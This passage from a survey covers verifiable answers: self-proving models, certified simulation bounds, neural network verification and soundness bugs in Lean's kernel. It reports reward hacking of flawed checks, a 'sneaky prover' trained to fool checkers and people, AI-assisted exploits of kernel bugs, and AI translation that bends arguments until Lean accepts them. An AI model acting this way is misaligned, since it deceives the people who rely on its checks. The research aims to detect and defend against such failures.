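The experiment shows that a network can learn to write certificates, but it doesn't solve a practical problem, since Euclid's algorithm finds both the gcd and the multipliers almost instantly. Amit and colleagues also name two limitations of their methods. The first is that each task needs its own model, whereas people use one language model for many tasks. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, coauthor Paradise (2026) lists as an open question whether a single model could learn to satisfy every checker in a restricted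 class. The second is that problems generated backward from their solutions may differ from those that users pose. The model may then learn patterns of the generator, as Lample and Charton's network did when it learned that integration makes formulas shorter.

### Checking in training and checking at use

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now a common way to train language models, and it uses nearly the same procedure. Paradise traces it to November 2024, when Lambert and colleagues used it to train Tülu 3, a family of language models. Their version penalizes moving too far from the original model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it outperformed an established training method on tests of mathematics and following instructions. Other researchers have since applied the approach to medical questions, computer vision and robotics.

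Amit and colleagues describe this work as an implementation of their method. That is reasonable for the training rule, which they note is standard in reinforcement learning, but the guarantee usually doesn't carry over. For mathematics problems, Tülu 3's check compares the model's final answer with a stored correct answer, so it can reward 18 as the gcd of 252 and 198 if somebody has already recorded 18. When a user asks about a new pair, there is no stored answer, and the model hasn't been trained to write multipliers. The model is more accurate on average, but the user has no way to confirm the particular answer they receive.

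Some checks work both during and after training. The gcd checker needs only the numbers, the answer and the multipliers, so a developer can use it to reward a model during training, and the developer or a user can later use it to check the model's answers. Lean can be used in the same way for proofs, as can a program that confirms a reply meets a simple instruction, such as a word limit.

An accepted answer carries a guarantee only if the check is also sound. According to Paradise, the checks used in this kind of training have "rarely been provably sound". If a check has a flaw, training can teach the model to exploit it, because a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, or does so only with small probability if it makes random choices.

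### Learned checkers

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a sound checker by hand. One alternative is to train a second network to check the answers. Prover–verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, train one network to produce answers that another will accept, and train the other to accept only correct ones.

Whether such a game produces a reliable checker depends partly on who moves first. Paradise summarises the results for yes-or-no questions with a single written certificate. These results concern equilibria, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the checker must commit to its strategy first, equilibria correspond exactly to sound and complete proof systems, because the prover can respond with its best attack and the checker needs a strategy that withstands every attack.

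If both players choose at the same time, a sound and complete system is still an equilibrium, but some equilibria are useless. Suppose the prover sends the same message with every answer and the checker ignores all messages. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the checker would ignore a better certificate and would learn nothing from reading identical messages. If the prover moves first, a sound and complete system need not be an equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be sound and complete.

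Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024, using school mathematics problems. They trained a small model as the checker and a larger one as both an honest prover and a sneaky prover. The honest prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that it accepted. The checker learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the known answers to the training problems.

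During training, the honest prover became more accurate and the checker became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the honest prover's solutions, which was the main aim. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, which training had made more persuasive to them.

This could not happen with the gcd checker, because no amount of training can produce valid multipliers for a wrong answer. A learned checker is trained only against particular provers, and its error rate against them doesn't bound its error rate against others. Training a model this way may well make its answers easier to follow, but it gives no worst-case guarantee that an accepted answer is correct. People who check answers themselves have the same problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a person who questions a language model about its answer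 and may accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, with a separate bound on each kind of mistake.

### When the prover and the checker see different data

The gcd checker and the model receive the same two numbers. When the input consists of measurements or human judgements, their copies may differ slightly. Amit, Rothblum and Goldwasser study this problem in *Interactive proofs with noisy data* (September 2026), which Couteau and colleagues summarise. In their setting, the prover and the checker each receive a separate copy of the input, with random errors that stay the same on every reading.

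In this setting, the checker only has to reject inputs that are far from satisfying the claim. Amit, Rothblum and Goldwasser show that such proofs exist for every problem that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly, if the honest prover's copy has no errors and the error rate is known. Without these conditions, some problems of this type have no such proof, assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography holds.

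Couteau and colleagues allow for disagreements that aren't random, such as those between two people who grade the same outputs. Their audit still works if its tolerance is more than twice the average disagreement. For example, if the developer's and the auditor's graders give opposite verdicts on 2% of outputs, the tolerance must be more than four percentage points.

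## Guaranteed error bounds for numerical predictions

A gcd is either right or wrong, but the answer from a physical simulation is nearly always slightly off, because simulations usually divide space into small cells and calculate with rounded numbers. For an approximate answer, a certificate can prove that the true value lies within a given interval. For instance, the numbers 1.414 and 1.415 certify the first digits of √2. A checker can confirm this without knowing √2, by verifying that 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more.

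*Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026) applies this idea to a heart treatment that kills small areas of muscle with an electric field. The simulation solves a partial differential equation, which relates the rates at which a quantity changes in different directions. A sequel, *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026), uses the same checker on a standard simulation package, programs written by language models, and neural networks.

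### Bounds from a potential and a current

The solver must return two fields, the electric potential (the voltage at every point) and the current. The potential must have the specified values on the electrode and the grounded boundary. The current must conserve charge, so that as much flows out of every region as flows in, and none may cross an insulating wall. Dovelos calls fields that meet these conditions admissible.

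A circuit with three 1-ohm resistors shows how two inaccurate fields can give guaranteed bounds. Terminal A is at 1 volt and terminal B at 0. One resistor joins A directly to B, and the other two form a second path through a point C. The true voltage at C is 0.5, which gives a total current of 1.5 amps and a resistance of 1/1.5, or about 0.667 ohms. Suppose a solver puts C at 0.6 volts and returns the currents in the third column:

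| Resistor | Current implied by the voltages | Current returned | True current |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A to C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C to B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Both fields are wrong but admissible, since the terminals have the right voltages and as much current enters C as leaves it.

The true voltages produce less heat than any other admissible voltages. The solver's voltages would produce 1² + 0.4² + 0.6² = 1.52 watts, so the true heat is at most 1.52 watts. At 1 volt, the heat in watts is 1 divided by the resistance in ohms, so the resistance is at least 1/1.52, or about 0.658 ohms. The true currents also produce less heat than any other currents that conserve charge and have the same total. The solver's currents would produce 0.9² + 0.6² + 0.6² = 1.53 watts for a total of 1.5 amps, so the resistance is at most 1.53/1.5² = 0.68 ohms.

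The mismatch between the two fields, η, measures how wrong they can be. Here η² = 0.1² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.05. According to a theorem that Prager and Synge published in 1947, η² is exactly the squared error of the first field plus that of the second, here 0.02 + 0.03. This is Pythagoras' theorem, because the two errors are at right angles. Multiplying them resistor by resistor and adding the products gives 0·(−0.1) + (−0.1)·0.1 + 0.1·0.1 = 0. They are always at right angles because the voltages have no error at the terminals and the currents have no net error at C.

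The true currents lie at a distance of η/2, about 0.112, from the average of the two guesses, so the current in the direct resistor must be within 0.112 of 0.95 amps. Such local bounds are fairly wide because they allow for the possibility that the whole error is in one place. They also improve more slowly than the interval for the total resistance. If the solver halves all its errors, the local intervals become half as wide, but the total resistance interval shrinks to about a quarter of its width.

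### The checker's two tests

In the real problem, the solver returns the current as a stream function. The function's value at a point is proportional to the current passing between that point and the central axis, so the current between any two points is proportional to the difference between their values. These differences sum to zero around any closed region, so charge is conserved automatically.

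The checker first compares the certificate with a written specification of the geometry, conductivities and boundary conditions. The boundary values must match exactly, and in Dovelos's tests the checker rejected certificates in which a single value was off by a billionth.

The second test computes η and the bounds by integrating over every cell. Ordinary rounding could make a bound slightly too narrow, so the checker uses ball arithmetic, which stores each number as a midpoint and a radius. With four decimal places (the checker uses far more), 1/3 becomes 0.3333 ± 0.00005. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.9999 ± 0.00015, which contains the correct value, 1.

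For an electrode of radius 1.25 mm touching heart muscle, Dovelos proves that the impedance (here the resistance) is between 93.950274 and 93.950276 ohms. The certificate also bounds the average electric field in each of 768 rings of tissue 0.25 mm wide. At 1,000 volts, with a lethal threshold of 700 volts per centimetre, the damage reaches at least 3.5 mm deep and stops by 3.75 mm. These depths are based on ring averages, so a ring counted as spared may still contain points above the threshold.

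The conductivities of blood and muscle are uncertain, but the conditions on the two fields don't involve them, so any weighted average of two admissible pairs is also admissible. Dovelos blends 17 certificates to show that the depth is between 3.5 and 3.75 mm for every ratio of blood to muscle conductivity from 1.7 to 3.75.

### Programs that solve the wrong equations

Engineers usually test a simulation with a grid convergence study. They repeat it on finer and finer grids, and if the answers settle down at a steady rate, a standard formula estimates the remaining error. But a program that solves the wrong equations can settle down just as well. Dovelos put five one-line bugs, one at a time, into a correct program. All five versions passed the convergence study, and the checker caught all five:

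| Bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated, not grounded | 94.16 | rejected |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | rejected |
| Conductivities of muscle and blood swapped | 136.7 | refuted (88.62–93.98) |
| Factor for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 | refuted (40.34–93.98) |
| Factor 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | refuted (93.90–93.98) |

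The checker rejected the first two because their boundary values didn't match the specification. The others had admissible fields, but the reported impedance lay outside the interval the checker computed from those fields. The first bug would be hard to notice without the checker, since its answer is only 0.2% off.

The buggy programs returned only a potential, so a separate program, the adapter, computed a current to go with it. The checker also tests the current, so nobody has to trust the adapter. The adapter finds a nearly optimal current for any admissible potential, even one that is zero everywhere away from the boundary. The upper limit of 93.98 in the table therefore comes from the adapter, and only the lower limit depends on the program under test.

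Language models wrote three more programs. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct 88-line solver, and the checker certified its answer of 93.8997 ohms to within 0.1%. Qwen 3.8, a smaller open model, wrote two programs. One crashed but still reported a normal exit. The other never used the boundary voltages in its equations, so it returned 0 volts at every interior point and an impedance of about 0.00006 ohms. Its results still converged on finer grids. The checker could prove only that the true value was between 0.00006 and 93.98 ohms, so it marked the answer unsupported. Three programs are too few to show how often language models make such mistakes.

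A convergence study can also mislead when the program is correct. In one study using FEniCSx, a widely used simulation package, the upper end of the error band was 0.0004 ohms below the true impedance. A more cautious safety factor would have widened the band enough to include the true value, but the user has to choose that factor.

### Neural networks with narrow bounds

A surrogate is a neural network that can predict in milliseconds what a solver takes seconds to compute. Dovelos's most successful surrogates use a reduced basis. They start from 17 or 64 solutions computed by an ordinary solver and extract a few patterns that can be combined to approximate all of them. The network predicts only how much of each pattern to use. The program sets the boundary values exactly and stores the current as a stream function, so every prediction is admissible and serves as its own certificate.

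One network takes the conductivity ratio as input, and another also takes the electrode's length. In 18 tests inside their training ranges, the certified interval for the impedance was at most 0.0021% wide. In 14 tests outside those ranges, it was between 0.3% and 25% wide. All 32 intervals contained the true value. The first network also predicted the impedance directly, and the checker proved that prediction wrong in every test. The impedance computed from the predicted potential was far more accurate than the direct prediction, because small errors in the potential have a much smaller effect on the impedance.

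The usual way to attach an error range to a network's prediction is a conformal interval. Suppose a developer has 20 examples that weren't used in training. They measure the network's error on each and use the 19th smallest error as the half-width of the interval. If a new example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 21 errors. The interval then covers the true value with probability at least 19/21, or just over 90%.

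The coverage probability of a conformal interval is an average over examples like those used for calibration. Inside the training ranges, Dovelos's 90% conformal intervals covered 17 of the 18 true values. Outside those ranges, they covered none of the 14, because the errors were at least nine times the calibrated half-width. The conformal method gives no warning when this happens. The certified intervals became wider, so the user could see that the predictions had become worse.

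*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) deals with changes in distribution differently. It covers learning algorithms that estimate a series of averages over the data, where the choice of each average may depend on earlier estimates. The developer publishes the learned result with all k estimates, and users check these estimates against their own data. For a given accuracy, the number of examples needed grows roughly as √k for learning but only as log k for checking. If the check succeeds, the result is very probably valid for that user's data, even if the developer's data were different. The guarantee still applies to a distribution rather than to a single prediction.

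### Why small errors gave useless bounds

Dovelos had more trouble with a Fourier neural operator, a network that predicts a whole field and represents part of its calculation as a sum of waves. In one test with a 1-volt electrode, half of the network's errors were below 0.36 millivolts and none was above 9 millivolts. Yet in every test, the certified interval for the impedance was at least a thousand times wider than the impedance.

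The cause was the grid, whose lines are as little as one nanometre apart at the electrode's corners because the field changes very sharply there. These lines run across the whole domain, so they also create thousands of extremely thin cells far from the corners. The true potential barely changes across most of these cells, but if the network's errors on the two sides of a one-nanometre cell differ by 0.1 millivolts, the result is a false field of 100,000 volts per metre. Since the bounds depend on the square of the field, a small voltage error can have an enormous effect on them.

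Conversely, a coarse grid can make the bounds very loose even when the solution is correct. When Dovelos sampled a correct solution every 0.2 mm, the lower bound on the impedance was at most about 0.01 ohms, although the true values were at least 30. This was fixed by having the network's output define fields on a mesh of triangles that are tiny only near the corners, which alone reduced the width of the intervals to 2.8–5.1%. Training the network to reduce the energy of the error, which the certificate measures, narrowed them to 0.89–1.37%. Using two or four times as many training examples hardly helped, but doubling the number of waves in each direction narrowed the intervals to 0.57–0.84%. Outside the training range, the bounds remained correct but were mostly useless, with widths up to 42 times the impedance.

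### The cost and the kinds of problem covered

Checking can take almost as long as solving, or longer. In Dovelos's first paper, the most precise checker took 17.8 seconds to check a solution that took 9.5 seconds to compute. A faster version took 1.09 seconds, and it accounts for a smaller share of the total time on larger problems. If a solver returns only a potential, the adapter adds about as much work as another solve.

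The Fourier neural operator took 0.27 seconds to make a prediction, and checking it took 1.1 seconds. FEniCSx took 0.7 seconds to solve the same problem. Including the check, the network therefore saved only 0.4 seconds out of 1.8, and its certified interval was at least 200,000 times wider. Surrogates would be more useful on large problems, where solving takes much longer than checking, but Dovelos hasn't tested any such problems.

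All the experiments use one kind of problem, in which the field doesn't change over time and doubling the voltage doubles the current everywhere. The theorem in this form requires both properties. Dovelos expects similar certificates to be possible in three dimensions and for materials whose conductivity increases with the field. The bounds cover only errors in solving the stated model, so they wouldn't reveal that the model describes the physics wrongly.

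For other equations, one can measure how far a prediction is from satisfying the equation and work out how large an error this could cause. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) does this for several neural operators. For example, suppose that −u″ = a between 0 and 1, with u fixed at both ends. If a prediction has the right end values and misses the equation by at most r, its error e satisfies |e″| ≤ r. The error at x is therefore at most r·x(1 − x)/2, which peaks at r/8 in the middle.

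How useful this is depends on the equation. For the example above, Hsiang and colleagues proved that the error was at most 0.016, and the actual error was 0.003. For a wave equation close to resonance, where small disturbances can grow very large, the bound was 18 and the actual error was 0.0007. A user who sees only the upper bound of 18 can't tell whether the prediction is bad or the bound is loose. A lower bound on the error could help, but *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) describes rigorous lower bounds as largely unexplored for physics-informed networks, which train on the equation itself.

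### Guarantees for every input in a region

A certified interval covers one prediction, but a developer may want to know that a network behaves acceptably for every input in some region. To check this, Hsiang and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits layer by layer, but the limits loosen exponentially as layers are added. For a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, they therefore fixed the input and proved that one forecast did not exceed 47.24°C anywhere in California. The bound applies only to the forecast, so the actual temperature could have been higher.

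Much of the research on whole regions concerns networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0 and leave other numbers unchanged. A verifier searches the region for an input that violates the required property. If it finds one, anyone can run the network on that input and confirm the violation. If it finds none, users need evidence that no such input exists.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives a small example. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes z₁ = max(0, x₁ − 3/4) and z₂ = max(0, x₂ − 3/4). The claim is that z₁ + z₂ never reaches 7/12. On this range z₁ is at most x₁/4, and likewise for z₂, so a counterexample would satisfy all of these:

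x₁ ≤ 1
x₂ ≤ 1
z₁ − x₁/4 ≤ 0
z₂ − x₂/4 ≤ 0
−z₁ − z₂ ≤ −7/12

Multiplying the first two inequalities by 1/4 and adding all five cancels everything on the left and leaves 1/4 + 1/4 − 7/12 = −1/12 on the right. This gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12, so no counterexample exists. The multipliers (1/4, 1/4, 1, 1, 1) are a Farkas certificate. The checker confirms that none is negative, that the left sides cancel, and that the right side is below zero. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for every contradictory system of this kind.

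(The paper itself prints the multipliers (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) for this example. They leave −x₁/4 − x₂/4 on the left, so its own checker would reject them, even though the claim is true.)

Inequalities such as z₁ ≤ x₁/4 only approximate a unit. When they are too loose to give a contradiction, the verifier splits the problem into cases. For example, if y = max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 1/2 − x) with x between 0 and 1, the verifier can split at x = 1/2. When x ≤ 1/2, the first unit is 0 and y = x − 1/2, which is at most 0. When x > 1/2, the second unit is 0 and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. So y never exceeds 1. The full certificate is a tree of cases with a Farkas certificate at the end of each branch. A network with N units can require up to 2ᴺ cases.

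Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added such certificates to the verifier Marabou. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, producing certificates increased running time by an average of 5.7%, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a formally verified checker for these certificates, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for ways to shorten them.

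Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers export all certificates as exact fractions. The search could still use rounded numbers, but the checker would make no rounding errors. Gokavarapu also proves that a contradictory system of inequalities in d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, regardless of the number of inequalities. A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), combines certificates for separate cases into one for the whole region. The companion paper has small worked examples but no software, so it doesn't show how large the certificates become for real networks.

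Even a bound proved with exact fractions may not hold when the network runs, because the network computes with rounded numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of the computer's operations and change their behaviour to match. Every verifier in the study gave wrong results for these networks.

Rounding also causes disputes in the annual competition for network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must violate the property without any tolerance before it can overrule another tool's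 proof. Tools must supply the input that causes any violation they report, but they don't have to supply a certificate when they report that a property holds.

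## What must still be trusted: the checker and the specification

Rounding, which Szász and colleagues exploited to fool verifiers, is only one thing an accepted certificate can depend on. The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted answer to be correct. For the gcd checker, the trusted base is a few lines of arithmetic, the compiler and processor that run them, and the definition of a greatest common divisor. For a theorem in Lean, it includes the kernel, the software and hardware that run the kernel, any translation between tools, and the theorem's formal statement.

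### Evaluation by the kernel or by compiled code

Many Lean proofs contain a long calculation. The usual approach is to write a program that returns "true" only for valid certificates, prove once that it has this property, and then run it on the certificate. With the command `decide`, Lean's kernel does the calculation itself. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the program to machine code, runs it, and adds the result to the proof as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. This is much faster, but a bug in the compiler could let a false theorem through. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary proofs need only three standard ones.

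Kaufmann and Saccomani compared the speed of the kernel and compiled code in checking circuit certificates. The kernel took 6.1 seconds to check a circuit that multiplies two 1-bit numbers. For 2-bit numbers, it used more than 40 gigabytes of memory within about two minutes. Compiled code checked each certificate in at most 0.2 seconds. They therefore used compiled code for their 64-bit circuits, and each of their theorems depends on one additional axiom stating that the check returned "true".

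*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) proves the conjecture for all numbers up to 10¹⁴ and forbids compiled evaluation. The conjecture says that three consecutive whole numbers are never all powerful. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 72 = 2³·3². Two consecutive numbers can both be powerful, as 8 and 9 are.

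Suppose that n, n+1 and n+2 are all powerful. If n were even, either n or n+2 would be divisible by 2 but not by 4 and so wouldn't be powerful. Hence n and n+2 are both odd. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³, so a program can list those below 10¹⁴ and look for pairs that differ by 2. There are seven, starting with 25 and 27. The number between these two is 26 = 2·13, which isn't powerful, and neither is the middle number in any of the other six pairs.

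The kernel could do this search in one piece up to 10⁸, but at 10⁹ it ran short of memory. Mian and Siddique divided the range up to 10¹⁴ into 3,204 intervals and proved once that the separate results together cover the whole range. They also wrote their own square root function, because the kernel can't evaluate the one in Lean's library. The checks took about 30 hours of processor time, plus 16 hours for an earlier theorem up to 10¹². The final theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. An ordinary program had already searched up to 10²², but nobody has documented its method.

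Guo and colleagues used compiled code, through Lean's `native_decide`, to check the eleven-variable Vasc inequality, whose two certificates contain nearly 1.5 million numbers. Each use of `native_decide` adds an axiom, but the number of these axioms is a poor measure of risk because they all depend on the same compiler. They also supply programs that repeat the checks outside Lean, so a false certificate would pass both sets of checks only if the compiled Lean code and these programs were both wrong.

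Compiled code has already made it possible to prove a contradiction in Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes an error in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When someone requested one byte at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same result was both empty and not empty. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more.

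Ilunga found the error while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers fully corrected it within five days of the report. The list of axioms showed that the false proof relied on compiled code. But the proofs of the Vasc inequality and the circuits depend on axioms of the same kind, so a reader can't use the list to tell a good proof from a bad one.

### Errors in the checkers

Even when a proof avoids compiled code, the kernel must still be trusted. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported an error in the Lean 3 kernel that would let it accept a false theorem. Lean 4 added features to make the kernel faster, and these introduced some errors.

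In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The proof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the error. Lean lets users define new kinds of data with parameters. In certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped unused parameters without checking them. An invalid expression used as one of these parameters was enough to derive a contradiction.

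Nanoda did check those parameters, but an unrelated error caused it to accept the invalid expression too. That error had been reported and fixed a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a short version of the false proof.

This was one of several such errors that people found with AI models that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits one to Patrick Hulin, who used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then used the company's models to search for more. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three of the resulting corrections:

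| Error | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|
| The kernel's answer to a question could depend on which questions came before | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| A test returned "no" when it should have rejected the input | nanoda accepted the false proof |
| A 32-bit counter could overflow | none, since nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime |

The counter was in the runtime, the supporting software that manages memory while Lean runs, rather than in the kernel's logic. It tracks how many places are using a piece of data, so that the runtime can free the memory when the count reaches zero. Forcing the counter past its maximum made it restart from a low number. The runtime could then free data that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could replace it. The attack required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

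In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. He compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find it won't start when your own breaks down. When he wrote this on 30 July, he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of a first batch of errors that Selsam had found. The errors came from deliberate attacks, not from theorems that anyone believed, but they show that a second checker can help. It helps less when both programs contain the same mistake, as in the second row of the table.

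All these errors require specially constructed input, so a mathematician's honest mistake is unlikely to trigger them. They matter more for proofs from an untrusted source. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such an error without being told to.

### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

A more thorough remedy is to prove that the checker is correct, as Alkassar and colleagues did for a checker in LEDA. Breitner first tried something closer to a certifying algorithm, a proof checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets. This worked for a sizeable part of Lean's mathematical library, but producing so many justifications was too slow for practical use. He then turned to proving the whole checker correct once, so that it needs no justifications when it runs.

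*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a proof checker for Lean. Claude wrote the checker and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, one can interpret all of them as true statements about sets, so the collection contains no contradiction provided that set theory itself has none. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

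Con-leche's correctness proof still depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. An error in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Con-leche also runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, which the proof doesn't cover. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler error would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

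Hardware faults are easier to guard against, because anyone can repeat a check on another machine, though this becomes difficult when a proof is very long. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, recounts how its author tried to check this proof and quickly ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to Breitner, when Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people who wanted to check it turned to con-leche.

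### Translation between tools

Two correct checkers can accept two valid certificates that together don't prove the intended result. This can happen when verifying multiplier circuits with AMulet2, a program that replaces a circuit's complicated final adder with a simpler one. A SAT solver shows that the replacement is equivalent to the original, and an algebraic certificate shows that the new circuit multiplies correctly.

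The solver shows that the original and new circuits are equivalent by proving that no assignment satisfies a formula stating that their outputs differ for some input. The checker confirms that the formula is unsatisfiable, but cannot check that it encodes the intended comparison. Suppose a programming mistake makes the formula compare the new circuit with itself. A circuit never differs from itself, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the checker correctly accepts the proof. The algebraic certificate is also valid, but it applies only to the new circuit, so the original could still be wrong.

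AMulet2's earlier check had a milder form of this problem. It compared the two adders on their own, so it didn't show that the new adder was connected to the rest of the circuit in the same way as the old one.

Kaufmann and Saccomani closed the gap by stating the whole argument as a single theorem in Lean. Lean reads the original circuit from its file and computes the formula itself, using the same two circuits that appear in the rest of the proof. The checker then checks the solver's proof against Lean's formula. If AMulet2 gave the solver a different formula, the checker rejects the proof because it refers to the wrong clauses.

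The correctness proof only had to cover one direction of the translation, which is that if the circuits differ for some input, the formula has a solution. So if the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuits agree. The formula might have solutions that don't correspond to any real difference, but these could only make the solver fail to find a proof that the circuits agree.

The file format doesn't have to record which of the circuit's inputs belong to which number, or in what order. AMulet2 supplies this information, and a person has to confirm it. Kaufmann and Saccomani therefore count it as part of the trusted specification, along with the program that reads the file.

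### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A specification can be wrong even when every program works as specified. Suppose someone specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list is useless for sorting, yet it meets this specification, and one can write a valid proof of this in Lean.

Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input rules out the empty list, but a program could still turn (3, 3, 1) into (1, 3). The specification must also require each value to appear as often in the output as in the input.

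Formal statements in mathematics can contain similar mistakes. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well formed, but nobody can prove it with a sound checker. People therefore tend to discover mistakes that make a theorem false when they try to prove it.

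A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. His version in effect requires primes p and q with p + q − n = 0, rather than p + q = n. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even n from 6 upwards. All six checks by different kernels accepted the proof. Evaluating the statement at n = 20 exposed the misstatement, because 3 and 3 satisfy the condition even though their sum is 6.

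A statement that looks right may still depend on an unusual definition. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows how a single line can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication. The theorem 1 + 0 = 0 can then be proved, and Lean's standard tools display it in that form. Someone checking the statement therefore has to read the definitions behind it too.

Checking some formal statements takes a lot of reading. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most complicated definitions.

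Xena argues that the best evidence for this statement is that Axiom proved it. This makes sense because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But the argument doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, since the theorem would still be true if the list also included objects that don't belong.

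### How often the formal and written versions differ

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 of these (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result, so the 13% is not a rate of mistranslation. Still, it shows that readers can't assume a paper's main theorem has been checked just because the paper comes with Lean code.

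The written proof may also differ from the formal one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. When an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but readers can't take the Lean proof as evidence that the written argument is correct.

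Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities in written mathematics correctly. The task is, in a precise sense, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is impossible in general. The result applies to methods that must work for every text, so a mathematician can still compare one formal statement with one written theorem.

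Besides reading the statement and trying it on particular numbers, a reader can compare it with a version that other people have examined. Mian and Siddique copied their definition of "powerful" exactly from Google DeepMind's public collection of formal conjectures. They also proved in Lean that the full conjecture, as stated there, implies their result. The shared definition counts 0 and 1 as powerful, which does no harm here because 2 isn't powerful, so three consecutive powerful numbers can't begin at 0 or 1.

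### The Yang–Mills proof

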